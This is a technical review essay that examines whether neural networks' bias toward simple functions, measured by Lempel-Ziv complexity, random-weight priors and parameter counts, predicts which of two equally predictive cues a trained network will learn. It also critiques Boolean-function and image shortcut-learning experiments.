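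Adding layers or a threshold term generally strengthens the preference for unbalanced labels. As the number of layers becomes very large, random ReLU networks almost always output the same label for every input. The input encoding can also matter. If a perceptron without a threshold term receives inputs of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite inputs always get opposite labels, and the labels are almost perfectly balanced. Mingard and colleagues regard this as an isolated exception, and networks with several layers behaved much as they did with 0 and 1.

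Label balance can't fully explain the training experiments either, because the error still rose with LZ when Valle Pérez and colleagues used only targets with maximum entropy. In that test they trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on 64 inputs drawn with replacement, about 50 of them distinct on average. But the error also rose with a measure of how often the label changes when one or two input digits flip, so the test doesn't show that description length explains what label balance doesn't.

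### Changing the strength of the bias

Simplicity and good generalisation may be correlated because some other property of networks causes both. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, the published version of the 2023 preprint, name this as the main weakness of the earlier work and try to address it by varying how strongly networks are biased towards simple functions. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units, whose output levels off for large positive or negative values. When the random weights in such networks are spread widely enough, the networks become chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. As they raised the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8, the bias towards functions with low LZ became weaker. The same change has almost no effect in ReLU networks.

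They then trained networks with a spread of either 1 or 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. On simple targets, the networks with a spread of 8 did much worse. These networks typically found functions more complex than the target, whereas those with a spread of 1 most often found a simpler one. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

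The explanation is that the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If P(f) halves at the same time, the two effects cancel and P(K), the total probability of all the functions at complexity K, is flat. Going up by 10 bits, for instance, gives about 1,000 times as many functions, each with about a thousandth of the probability. For a spread of 1, the researchers describe the measured curve as nearly flat, although the paper's abstract says the bias "exactly" counteracts the growth in numbers. At a spread of 8, they estimate that the simplest functions are still 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only about 3 × 10^(−39), so even the simplest functions would hardly ever appear, and almost every random network computes something complex.

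Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. A function that disagrees with the target on a fraction ε of inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m training examples drawn at random. With 64 examples, this probability is 37% for a function that is wrong on 2 of the 128 inputs, and about 1 in 5,000 for one that is wrong on 16. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target, then multiplied the average by P(K). The resulting distribution over complexity matched the main trends in the trained networks for several targets and training-set sizes. It changed little when they used one or fifty functions instead of five.

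This is probably the best evidence that the prior of a random network shapes what a trained one learns, but it is weaker evidence for description length in particular. A network in the chaotic regime treats similar inputs very differently, so a larger weight spread makes the computed functions more sensitive to small changes in the input as well as harder to compress, and the experiment varies both together. The same problem is more obvious in the image experiments, where Mingard and colleagues used the critical sample ratio. They found that a larger spread gave higher ratios in random networks and worse generalisation on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But chaos should raise this ratio anyway. They could not calculate the Bayesian prediction for these larger networks, and argue from the similarity of the plots that the same principles apply.

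### Does training sample from the prior?

The standard way to train a network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. In practice nobody trains a network by drawing random weights until a draw fits the data, so the prior predicts what a trained network will do only if SGD finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as random draws that fit.

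In a first comparison, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 118 of the 128 inputs of a single target with an LZ of 84, which left only 1,024 functions that fit the training data. They counted how often two variants of SGD found each function. These frequencies agreed well with the probabilities from a Gaussian process whose weights had a large spread, but much less well when the spread was smaller. The variance of the weights after training was at most a tenth of what they had assumed, which they thought might mean that SGD adds its own bias. They called the results promising but left the question open.

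In a later and much larger comparison, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, stopping each when it first fitted all the training data. They identified the function each network had learned by its labels on a fixed set of test inputs. The experiments covered fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, several variants of SGD, and data that included images, film reviews and radar signals. How often training found each function correlated very well with the function's probability under random sampling, which they again estimated with a Gaussian process. They concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size and learning rate.

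This is strong evidence about why networks generalise, because the probabilities of the functions that fit can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. It is weaker evidence about how networks choose between two cues. If random sampling favoured colour over shape by 4 to 1 and SGD favoured neither, the two methods' probabilities for each function would differ by a factor of 4 or less. That difference would be hardly visible on such a scale, but it would change the outcome of a cue experiment. In the experiments with a squared-error loss, Mingard and colleagues also compared only functions that both methods had found, so the comparison would leave out a function that one method found often and the other never found.

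Later work debates this idea as the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines it as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions of weight space are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces. One line of evidence for it comes from adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. The resulting networks still fit the original data but generalise badly, and according to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), they occupy much smaller volumes. However, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of neural networks, when the width is large compared with the depth. In that case, networks need gradient descent to generalise well. The proof doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which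 used other tasks, but it means we can't assume that SGD and random sampling will agree.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) try to reconcile two sets of conflicting experiments. In one, networks drawn at random until they fitted the training data generalised poorly, while in the other, volume estimates made with a method from molecular dynamics supported the hypothesis. The two sets of experiments used different amounts of training data. Pakman and colleagues tested amounts in between, using binary networks, and found that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training data grow. It isn't clear what this implies for tied cues. More data ordinarily help by ruling out wrong functions, but adding inputs on which the cues agree never rules out either cue, so the usual reason for gradient-based training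 and random sampling to converge may not apply.

The networks in the Boolean experiments were also small and fully connected. Some papers, including one from 2022 by Bhattamishra and colleagues, argue that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have a bias towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues cite these papers, but think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the one already present in random networks.

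### Why the rules were never tied

All the research on random networks described here aimed to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all. To study that, an experimenter chooses a target function, trains a network on a sample of its labels and counts the errors on the rest. The target is the right answer by definition, and a good training set rules out other functions.

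Random training samples are very good at distinguishing between rules. Take the rules "copy the first input" and "copy the fourth input", which agree on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. Of the roughly 2.4 × 10^37 ways to choose 64 training inputs, only the set of all agreement inputs leaves the two rules tied. A competing-cue design uses that set on purpose. The probability of fitting the training data, which largely determined the Bayesian prediction, is then 1 for both rules.

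The theory that Valle Pérez and colleagues built on their results doesn't cover ties either. It uses P(S), the total probability of all functions that fit the training data, to calculate an upper limit on the expected error. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits in two classes, the limit was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR10, the limit was 48.5% and the error was 32%. These limits are quite good by the field's standards. But P(S) adds the probabilities of the colour rule and the shape rule together, so it doesn't depend on how the total is split between them. The calculation also assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, and in a competing-cue design that source contains only agreement inputs.

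These studies tested which functions are common under random weights and how well training recovers one known target from a sample of its labels. None of them trained a network on data designed so that two named rules fit it equally well. Their purpose didn't require it, since both rules give the correct label for every input on which they agree, and a network that had learned either one would count as having generalised perfectly.

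## Does the simplicity bound say which of two cues will win?

Because those studies never tied two rules, anyone who wants a prediction about cues has to infer it from the simplicity bound, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b). The bound sets a higher limit on the probability of a simpler function, and the inference assumes that the function with the higher limit is also the more probable one. But a function can fall below its limit by any amount. Write D(f) for this shortfall in bits, so that

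log₂ P(f) = −aK̃(f) + b − D(f).

For two rules f₁ and f₂, subtracting gives

log₂ [P(f₁) / P(f₂)] = a[K̃(f₂) − K̃(f₁)] + D(f₂) − D(f₁).

The first term is the difference in complexity, which we can estimate in advance. The bound implies only that neither D in the other two terms is negative. Suppose the first term favours the colour rule by 10 bits, but the colour rule falls 15 bits further below its limit than the shape rule. Then the shape rule is 32 times as probable as the colour rule, and both still satisfy the bound.

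### Simple functions that are rare

Levin's coding theorem doesn't have this gap, because a string whose shortest program has length K is guaranteed a probability of at least 2^(−K). Networks have no similar guarantee, since a rule can have a short description even when very few weight settings compute it.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, looked for simple but rare outputs in four maps: a machine with a small fixed memory, economic time series, RNA folding and random polynomial curves. They found them in all four, and report the same pattern in essentially every known example of simplicity bias, including neural networks. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) even calls an abundance of such outputs a signature of simplicity bias. A compressor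 that misses patterns can't explain them. It would make a simple output look complex, which would put the output above its apparent limit rather than below. (A compressor with too few distinct values can contribute, because it gives the same score to outputs whose true complexities differ.)

Simple outputs can be rare for different reasons in different maps. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* compares two symmetric shapes of a 15-base RNA chain, both with an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits. One is about 560 times as probable as the other, a difference in shortfall of 9 bits, because the rarer shape needs several isolated bonds, which are hard to form. A long run of zeros followed by an equally long run of ones is also very simple, but the machine with a small memory has trouble producing it because the machine would have to count the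 zeros.

Alaskandarani and Dingle consider these shortfalls a more serious problem for prediction than the choice of universal machine. The constants introduced by that choice matter less as outputs become more complex, but outputs that are simpler than their probability would suggest occur at every scale.

### Copying an input or comparing two

An appendix to Mingard and colleagues' 2023 preprint contains a case that one can turn directly into a choice between cues. It uses several target functions of five inputs, each with a 32-bit truth-table string. One string is 0011 repeated eight times, and another is 1001 repeated eight times. The second string never appeared in 10^8 random draws of the weights.

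When the inputs are listed in numerical order, the last two cycle through 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first string therefore represents the rule "copy the fourth input", and the second represents "output 1 if the last two inputs are equal". The table also includes a third rule, which will be relevant later.

| Last two inputs | Copy the fourth input | Last two are equal | Last two are both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
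| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The LZ algorithm cuts each of the first two strings into four phrases whether it reads them forward or backward, and at log₂(32) = 5 bits per phrase, both come to 20 bits. Both rules also output 1 for half of the inputs, so label balance doesn't separate them. They agree on the 16 inputs that end in 1 and disagree on the 16 that end in 0. A competing-cue experiment would train on the inputs where they agree and test on the rest.

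The equality rule's string never appeared in the 10^8 draws, but the rule may be no rarer than average. There are 2^32 functions of five inputs, so one of average probability would have an expected count of only 0.02. The rule's probability is still well below its upper limit. Some 32-bit strings have an LZ above 32, which makes a less than 1, so with b set to 0 the limit for a function with an LZ of 20 bits is above 2^(−20). A function at that limit would appear about 95 times or more.

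The preprint gives no probability for the copying rule, but the single-layer perceptron offers some guidance. With uniform weights and no threshold term, the formula 2^(−n)/n! gives a probability of 1 in 3,840 for copying one of five inputs. The equality rule has a probability of exactly zero, with or without a threshold term. It requires positive scores for 00000 and 00011, and scores of zero or less for 00001 and 00010. But the two pairs contain the same digits in total, so their scores add up to the same number, which can't be both positive and not positive. LZ rates the rules as equally complex, yet the perceptron can compute only one of them. (The same argument rules out both functions in a perceptron example from the supplement to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, which describes them as similar in complexity but unequal in probability.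 That example appears to be a mistake.)

Deeper networks can compute the equality rule, but the sampling result suggests they rarely do so by chance. If copying is common in deep networks as well, a network trained on the 16 agreement inputs should nearly always learn copying rather than equality. This is an inference rather than an experimental result. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on each target separately, using random samples of its labels. With 16 of the 32 inputs used for training, networks could learn the copying rule but generalised less well on the equality rule. With seven-bit inputs and 100 of the 128 used for training, they generalised well on the repeated 1001 string too. So networks can learn a rare function when the data exclude its competitors, but the training data in the cue experiment would never exclude copying.

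Another, more mundane reason to expect copying is that the last input is always 1 in training, so nothing in the data indicates that it matters. To follow the equality rule, the network would have to reverse its response to the fourth input when the last input changed.

Other measures of description length would break the tie correctly, since copying needs no logic gates and equality needs at least one. The case therefore counts against LZ more than against description length in general. But one gate and the name of a second input add only a few bits, and no finite number of bits would account for the difference in the perceptron.

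### Why a small total probability doesn't help

Mingard and colleagues note that simple, rare functions have a small total probability. The argument comes from *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*. Each function that falls at least Δ bits below its limit has a probability of at most 2^(−Δ) times that limit. The limits can't add up to more than a constant, because they correspond to lengths of code words, and a code has room for only a few short words. The total probability of these functions is therefore at most 2^(−Δ) times that constant, however many there are. For the maps in the paper, the limits typically added up to between 10 and 100, so functions at least 10 bits below their limits could account for at most 1% to 10% of random draws.

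This is reassuring for someone who draws random weights and looks at the resulting function, but an experimenter chooses the two cues deliberately. People pick "the last two inputs are equal" because it is easy to state, and the argument doesn't limit how often they pick rare functions this way. The paper notes that the result is cumulative and doesn't imply that all outputs of a given complexity lie near the bound.

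Functions far below their limits can be common among those that fit the training data, even if they are rare among random draws. Suppose functions at least 20 bits below their limits have a total probability of 1 in 100,000, while the functions that fit the training data have a total probability of 1 in a million. Then every function that fits could be at least 20 bits below its limit.

One might try to estimate the shortfall separately, from the complexity of the inputs. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs whose probability is far below the bound come only from unusually simple inputs. In the RNA example, the most complex sequence that folds into the rare shape has a complexity of 8.6 bits, compared with 21.4 bits for the common shape. Including input complexity improved predictions for RNA and for the machine with a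 small memory, but less so for a perceptron. For a network, the inputs are the weights, so one would have to find the weight settings that compute each rule before predicting which rule wins, and the prediction would no longer come from the description of the rules alone.

### From bits to odds

Even if both functions lie exactly at their limits, the odds between them depend on a, though the other constant, b, cancels. The usual estimate of a is about 0.7 for deep networks with seven inputs, so an LZ difference of one phrase, or 7 bits, gives odds of about 32 to 1, rather than the 128 to 1 it would give if a were 1.

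The same two rules have different odds in a perceptron. Mingard and colleagues (2019) call this kind of estimate rough, and note that a perceptron can compute far fewer functions than a network with a hidden layer, though the largest complexity may be similar. A perceptron with a threshold term can compute about 8 billion (2^33) functions of seven inputs. If the largest LZ stays at 179, a is 33/179, or about 0.18, and the 7-bit difference gives odds of only 2.5 to 1.

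Researchers can also fit a and b to a sample of outputs. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* says that this takes little sampling, and that one can often predict the constants without any. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* sets b to 0. Either approach is good enough to draw a line above a cloud of points that spans many orders of magnitude. But the formula for the odds also contains two shortfalls, and in the RNA example these differed by 9 bits, more than the 7-bit gap. A small difference in K̃ therefore doesn't give firm odds.

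### A cue is not one function

In the five-input experiment, training would fix 16 of the 32 outputs, leaving 2^16 = 65,536 functions that fit the training data. On the inputs where the cues disagree, one of these functions always copies the fourth input, another always follows equality, and the rest match copying on some inputs and equality on the others.

An experimenter has to decide which of these functions count as following a cue. If matching at least 12 of the 16 disagreement inputs is enough, each cue covers 2,517 functions. The relevant odds are then

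(sum of P(f) over the functions that mostly copy) / (sum of P(f) over the functions that mostly follow equality).

Functions that copy a cue with a few exceptions can matter as much as the pure copying rule. Suppose a function's probability halves with each extra bit in its description. Stating which of the 16 disagreement inputs is the exception takes 4 extra bits, so each function with one exception is 1/16 as probable as pure copying. There are 16 such functions, so together they are as probable as the pure rule. The 120 functions with two exceptions add the same amount again (ignoring the bits needed to state the number of exceptions).

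If exceptions affected both cues equally, the odds would stay the same. That is unlikely in real networks, because inputs that share most of their digits tend to get the same label. One cue may therefore have many fairly probable near-copies and the other only a few. Comparing K̃ for the two pure rules does not account for this difference.

Some functions that fit the training data favour neither cue. The rule in the last column of the table, "output 1 if the last two inputs are both 1", gives the right label for all 16 training inputs. It outputs 0 on all 16 disagreement inputs, so it matches each cue on 8 of them. Its LZ is 17.5 bits, lower than that of either cue, and label balance favours it too, since it outputs 1 for only 8 of the 32 inputs. If LZ decided the outcome, this rule would beat both cues. Average agreement would then be 50% for each cue, the same as if half the networks copied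 and half followed equality.

In image experiments, far more functions fit the training data. The training images of Scimeca and colleagues covered only three of the 81 possible combinations of properties. Even if we count only functions that treat all images with the same combination alike, about 10^37 fit the training data.

### From random weights to trained networks

A prediction about a trained network also requires SGD to behave roughly like random sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues state this as an informal assumption: SGD samples the region of zero training error "close to uniformly". They add that the bias toward simple functions will probably be important even if the assumed distribution of weights doesn't exactly match SGD's, because different functions occupy exponentially different volumes of weight space.

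But an SGD preference too small to show up on that scale could still decide between two cues, and the five-input example shows how one could arise. Because the last input is always 1 in training, plain SGD changes each first-layer weight on that input by exactly as much as it changes the unit's threshold term. Random sampling doesn't link the two in this way. When the last input becomes 0 at test, the network loses the part of the shift that came from those weights. That could push its outputs towards one label for reasons unrelated to the complexity of either rule.

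### What the bound might predict on average

Defenders of the bound can accept all of this and still make a statistical claim. Dingle and colleagues describe the bound as tight for most inputs, meaning that random draws usually produce outputs whose probabilities are near their limits. Averaged over random draws, the ratio of an output's limit to its probability equals the sum of all the limits, which was typically between 10 and 100. At most one draw in ten can have a ratio more than ten times the average, so at least 90% of draws give outputs whose probabilities are within a factor of 100 to 1,000 of their limits, or about 7 to 10 bits.

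For the bound to show which of two functions is more probable, only the simpler one has to be near its limit, because the other can't exceed its own. If someone draws two functions from random networks with similar constants, there is at least an 80% chance that neither falls more than 10 bits short of its limit. In those cases, the simpler function is sure to be more probable if the gap in K̃, multiplied by a, is more than 10 bits. For deep networks with seven inputs, this takes an LZ gap of about 14 bits, or two phrases.

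Alaskandarani and Dingle tested this kind of prediction without using a or b. For each of their four maps, they took 10,000 pairs of outputs, predicted that the simpler output was more probable, and guessed when the complexities were equal. They chose the pairs either by drawing random inputs, which favours probable outputs, or by choosing uniformly from the list of outputs.

| Map | Correct, pairs from random inputs | Correct, pairs chosen uniformly |
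|---|---|---|
| Machine with a small memory | 79% | 63% |
| Time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folding | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so complexity clearly helps predict which of two outputs is more probable. The uniform figures for the last three maps are probably too high, because Alaskandarani and Dingle sampled only part of those maps and would have missed many rare outputs. They consider the 63% figure close to the true value. None of the four maps is a neural network.

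An experimenter's cues don't resemble either kind of sample. Experimenters choose a rule like "copy the fourth input" deliberately, not by drawing random weights, and it is far simpler than almost any function chosen uniformly. If pairs of cues still behave roughly like sampled pairs, and if SGD and the impure versions of each cue don't systematically favour the more complex rule, the bound supports a weaker prediction. Over many pairs of cues, chosen without regard to how networks treat them, networks should follow the simpler cue more often than not, and more reliably as the gap in complexity widens.

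At success rates like those in the table, the simpler cue would still lose in between a fifth and a third of pairs. A single experiment on colour and shape would therefore be weak evidence about the bound, whichever cue won.

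## What kinds of complexity have competing-cue experiments measured?

A cue experiment can test the bound only if someone has measured how complex each cue is. Researchers who run these experiments usually have a view about which cue is simpler, but few have calculated each cue's complexity in bits.

One early experiment measured complexity by training time instead. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, drew black-and-white images of 30 × 30 pixels, each with two cues. One cue was a random scatter of 27 pixels, spread evenly over the image for the first class, gathered in the centre for the second and towards the corner for the third. The other was a set of three small symbols, also 27 pixels in total, with one plus sign and two crosses for the first class, two plus signs and one cross for the second, and three plus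 signs for the third. After training on images with both cues, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units correctly classified 96% of images with only the scatter and 33% of images with only the symbols, which is chance. Networks with up to ten hidden layers gave similar results.

Wolnitza and Dellen define the complexity of a cue as the number of training iterations a network needs to learn it. Networks took about 95 passes through the data to learn the scatter alone and about 849 to learn the symbols alone. They suggest that training settles on whichever solution it can reach in fewer steps.

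This seems plausible, but training time isn't description length, and in this experiment the two may well favour different cues. The scatters are random, so a few are misleading. Networks trained on scatters alone got 0.75% of the test images wrong, while networks trained on symbols alone got none wrong. If no scatter rule can do much better, a description of the 22,500 training labels that uses the scatter also has to list about 170 exceptions, which takes up to 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of program text. Unless a program that counts plus signs is longer than a program for the scatter by at least that much, the minimum description length principle favours the symbols, which the networks ignored. They started to use the symbols only when Wolnitza and Dellen made 23% of the scatters misleading.

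### What stood in for description length

Other researchers chose cues that differed in difficulty. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 design by Shah and colleagues, who joined two pictures into one image. A handwritten 0 appeared with a car for one label, and a handwritten 1 appeared with a truck for the other. None of their networks used the vehicle, even with larger networks or adversarial training, and replacing the vehicle did not change the output. Telling a 0 from a 1 is surely simpler than telling a car from a truck, and the shortest programs for the two tasks probably differ in the same direction. But the gap is so wide that almost any notion of simplicity predicts this result, so the experiment can't show which notion is right.

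Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained classifiers on synthetic images that varied in shape, texture and colour. Some images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Later papers cite this work as finding that networks prefer features related linearly to the label over those related nonlinearly. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research that defined a feature's difficulty as the minimum network complexity needed to extract it, and found that networks preferred easy features even when difficult ones predicted the label better.

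In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues measured complexity for far more features, but did not make those features equally predictive. They extracted 10,000 features from one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their measure uses V-information, which is how much a decoder of limited power can learn about one variable from another. For example, encrypting an image destroys none of its information but leaves such a decoder with almost nothing it can use. A feature counts as simple if a linear decoder can read it from the network's early layers, and as complex if it becomes readable only near the end.

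Fel and colleagues found that complex features contributed less to the fully trained network's outputs, but there was no such trend after only one pass through the training data. It would be hard to turn this into a prediction, because the complexity scores come from the same trained network. The most important features also became readable at earlier layers as training went on, so a feature may score as simple because the network relies on it, rather than the other way round.

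Three more papers complete the table below. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) computed a prequential code length for each cue and used these lengths to predict how much training data a network needs to switch cues. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed the network but not the cues.

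| Study | Cues | How they read the choice | Notion of complexity | Known before the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolnitza and Dellen | Scatter, symbols | Test images with one cue | Training time on each cue alone | Used to explain the choice afterwards |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Shape, texture, colour; linear and nonlinear features | Features the trained network represents | Linear or nonlinear relation to the label | Yes, set by the design |
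| Shah and colleagues | Digit, vehicle | Replacing half of the image | Digit taken to be simpler | Assumed |
| Scimeca and colleagues | Colour, shape, size, orientation | Test images with the properties mixed | Parameters in the smallest network that fits the cue | Used to explain the choice afterwards |
| Fel and colleagues | 10,000 features, not tied | Contribution to the outputs | Layers at which a linear decoder can read the feature | No, taken from the trained network |
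| Teney and colleagues (2024) | Grey strip, digit | Test images with one cue randomised | LZ of the untrained network | Yes, but for the network, not the cues |
| Teney and colleagues (2025) | Digit, photograph | Test images with one cue randomised | Total variation of a network's output | Not measured for the cues |
| Marty and colleagues | Digit shape, colour, watermark | Shuffling one cue at test | Prequential code length | Computed separately from the choice |

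Only one of these eight studies, by Marty and colleagues, calculated a code length in bits for each cue. Scimeca and colleagues calculated a quantity that can be converted into bits, and in their 2024 paper Teney and colleagues applied a compressor to the network's outputs. The other studies relied on learning speed, ease of decoding or a judgement about which cue was simpler.

Some recent work on shortcuts doesn't involve complexity. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), for example, is about how reliable a cue is and when in training it is reliable. Fel and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Hermann and others argue that fully explaining a network's preferences requires knowing both how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network. Availability is close to what many people mean by simplicity,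 but a feature that covers most of the image, for instance, can be highly available without having a short description.

### The smallest network that fits a cue

Scimeca and colleagues come closest to directly testing the description-length explanation on exactly tied image cues. Their fully connected network and transformer relied so heavily on colour that the other cues could not be ranked, but ResNet20, their 20-layer convolutional network, relied most on colour, then size, then shape, then orientation. When they removed colour and trained again, the order of the other three stayed the same.

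To explain the ranking, they define the complexity of a cue as the complexity of the simplest model that reproduces its labels almost perfectly:

K(cue) = min K(f), over all models f whose loss on the cue's labels is below a small threshold δ.

Nobody can compute this quantity, so the researchers made two substitutions. They considered only versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels (parallel filters in a layer), and they used the number of parameters in place of K(f). A version counted as fitting the cue if its training error was below 1%. The labels must have come from images in which the properties varied independently, since all four cues have the same labels on the agreement inputs and would get the same parameter count.

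| Cue | Parameters needed | Place in ResNet20's preferences | Place by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The figure for orientation is a lower limit, because none of the versions they tried could fit the labels.

The order of the cues by complexity matches the order of preference exactly. Four cues have 24 possible orderings, so a random ordering would match with a probability of 1 in 24, or about 4%. This is weak evidence for the explanation. Training from ten random starting points and using three architectures make the order of preference more certain, but the comparison with complexity still uses only four cues. Almost any theory would also put colour first, since a network can read it from any pixel that isn't black. The other three cues have six possible orderings,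 so a random ordering of them would match with a probability of 1 in 6.

Scimeca and colleagues could have tested the explanation on new cues, because they ran the same experiment on photographs of faces. All three architectures preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age. They treat ethnicity as a simple cue like colour, but they give no complexity estimate for any of the face cues. If they had, and the order had matched again, the chance of both matches occurring by coincidence would have been 1 in 144. The face experiment is also harder to interpret than the one with drawn shapes, because the three cues together could not account for the networks' accuracy on the agreement inputs. This suggests that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

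### Basins of attraction

Scimeca and colleagues cite the simplicity bound to argue that more weight settings compute a simple cue than a complex one, so training is more likely to reach a setting that computes the simple cue. To check this, they took a ResNet20 that followed a particular cue, added random noise to its weights, and retrained it for 50 passes through the data. If it took more noise to make the network abandon its cue, they inferred that the cue had a larger basin of attraction, the region of weight space from which training leads to that cue.

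Colour had the largest basin, followed by shape, size and orientation. The paper describes this as largely following the order of preference, but shape and size are reversed. ResNet20 prefers size to shape, and size needs fewer parameters, yet shape has the larger basin. If basin size measures how many weight settings follow a cue, the number of settings can't explain why ResNet20 prefers size to shape.

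The measure may be at fault, because the amount of noise is a distance rather than a volume. In a space of 100,000 dimensions, a ball with a radius 1% larger has about 10^432 times the volume. Real basins also aren't balls, so a cue's basin could have a small radius in most directions and still have a larger volume than its rivals. Scimeca and colleagues also traced paths of nearly zero training loss between networks that followed different cues, and the networks along most of the path from colour to orientation followed colour. A single path is even weaker evidence about volume. The middle step is therefore still mostly an assumption.

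### From parameters to bits

A parameter count can be a legitimate description length, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives it as an example. If each parameter takes a fixed number of bits, one can send the whole model in that many bits times the number of parameters. As with any such code, at most 2^k models can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. But this length, plus a constant for the architecture, is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest program, and the bound can be very loose. At 32 bits per parameter, the smallest ResNet that fits colour takes 38,400 bits, while a program that finds the first non-black pixel and reports its colour might take a thousand.

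The count also depends heavily on the family of networks, just as description length depends on the reference language. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position, so it can detect a colour anywhere in the image with few parameters. A fully connected unit needs a separate weight for each of the 12,288 numbers in a 64 × 64 colour image, so one such unit has ten times as many parameters as the whole ResNet. The complexity estimates came from ResNets, as did the only full ranking of the four cues in the main experiment, so the estimates and the ranking are not fully independent. The other two architectures provide a more independent check, and colour comes first in both.

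The measure also gives only the smallest network that was successfully trained, and a smaller one may exist. A rule with a short program would therefore look complex if it were hard to learn by gradient descent. Orientation may be an example, although its rule probably does need a longer program in most languages. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and Scimeca and colleagues merged such orientations into one label, so a program must account for the shape before it can name the orientation.

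Parameter counts don't fit easily into the simplicity bound either. The bound compares functions that a single network computes with different weights, and all of these have the same number of parameters. One could instead count only the weights that each rule needs. If a rule requires k weights to be set to a precision of c bits each, and the other weights hardly matter, random weights will compute it with a probability of roughly 2^(−ck). This favours rules that need few weights, whatever the length of their programs. But it isn't clear that the other weights would hardly matter, because the channels a rule doesn't need still feed into the output. The predicted odds are also far too extreme. At one bit per parameter, the gap of 3,400 parameters between colour and size gives odds of more than 10^1,000 to 1, yet size had some influence on ResNet20. Only the order of the counts is usable as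 a prediction.

The study shows that networks can have strong, repeatable preferences between cues that fit the training data equally well, and that very different architectures share the strongest of these preferences. It also gives some evidence that ResNets prefer cues that smaller ResNets can fit. Later accounts attribute more than this to the study. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says the full order of preference among the four cues holds regardless of architecture and training algorithm, and gives Kolmogorov complexity as the reason. Scimeca and colleagues used two training algorithms, but used the second only for the transformer, so the experiment can't separate the algorithm's effect from the architecture's.

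### Changing the network instead of the cues

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues began with networks with random weights, as the Boolean experiments did, but also related their findings to the choice of cue. They evaluated each network at many inputs and measured the complexity of its outputs in several ways, including LZ. Networks with ReLU units produced simple functions whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, the functions became more complex as the weights grew. Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, low or high, that can be observed before training.

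In the cue experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a strip of uniform grey. The network had to output a number between 0 and 1 that increased with the digit. The strip's brightness also increased with the digit, except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. This made the digit a slightly better predictor than the strip. The networks differed in their type of unit and in a prefactor, a constant that multiplies the input to each unit. With tanh, Gaussian and sine units, a larger prefactor gave untrained networks a higher LZ.

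They then trained the networks and tested them on images in which either the strip or the digit was random. Networks with a low initial LZ relied on the strip. Accuracy on the digit rose with the prefactor up to an intermediate value and then fell. (Accuracy here means 1 minus the average error. The paper treats 0.5 as chance, but guesses spread evenly between 0 and 1 would be off by a third on average and score about 0.67.)

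An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation across four cues, because the cues stayed the same and the reliance changed with the network. However, Teney and colleagues calculated LZ for the functions that untrained networks compute, not for the strip rule or the digit rule. They explain the peak in digit accuracy as the point where the network's preferred complexity matches that of the digit task, but their only evidence for the task's complexity is the location of the peak. With a separate estimate, they could have predicted that location. Their formal statement of the theory says that the complexity of the trained network increases with that of the untrained one, but by an unknown function, so it predicts the direction of a shift but not its size.

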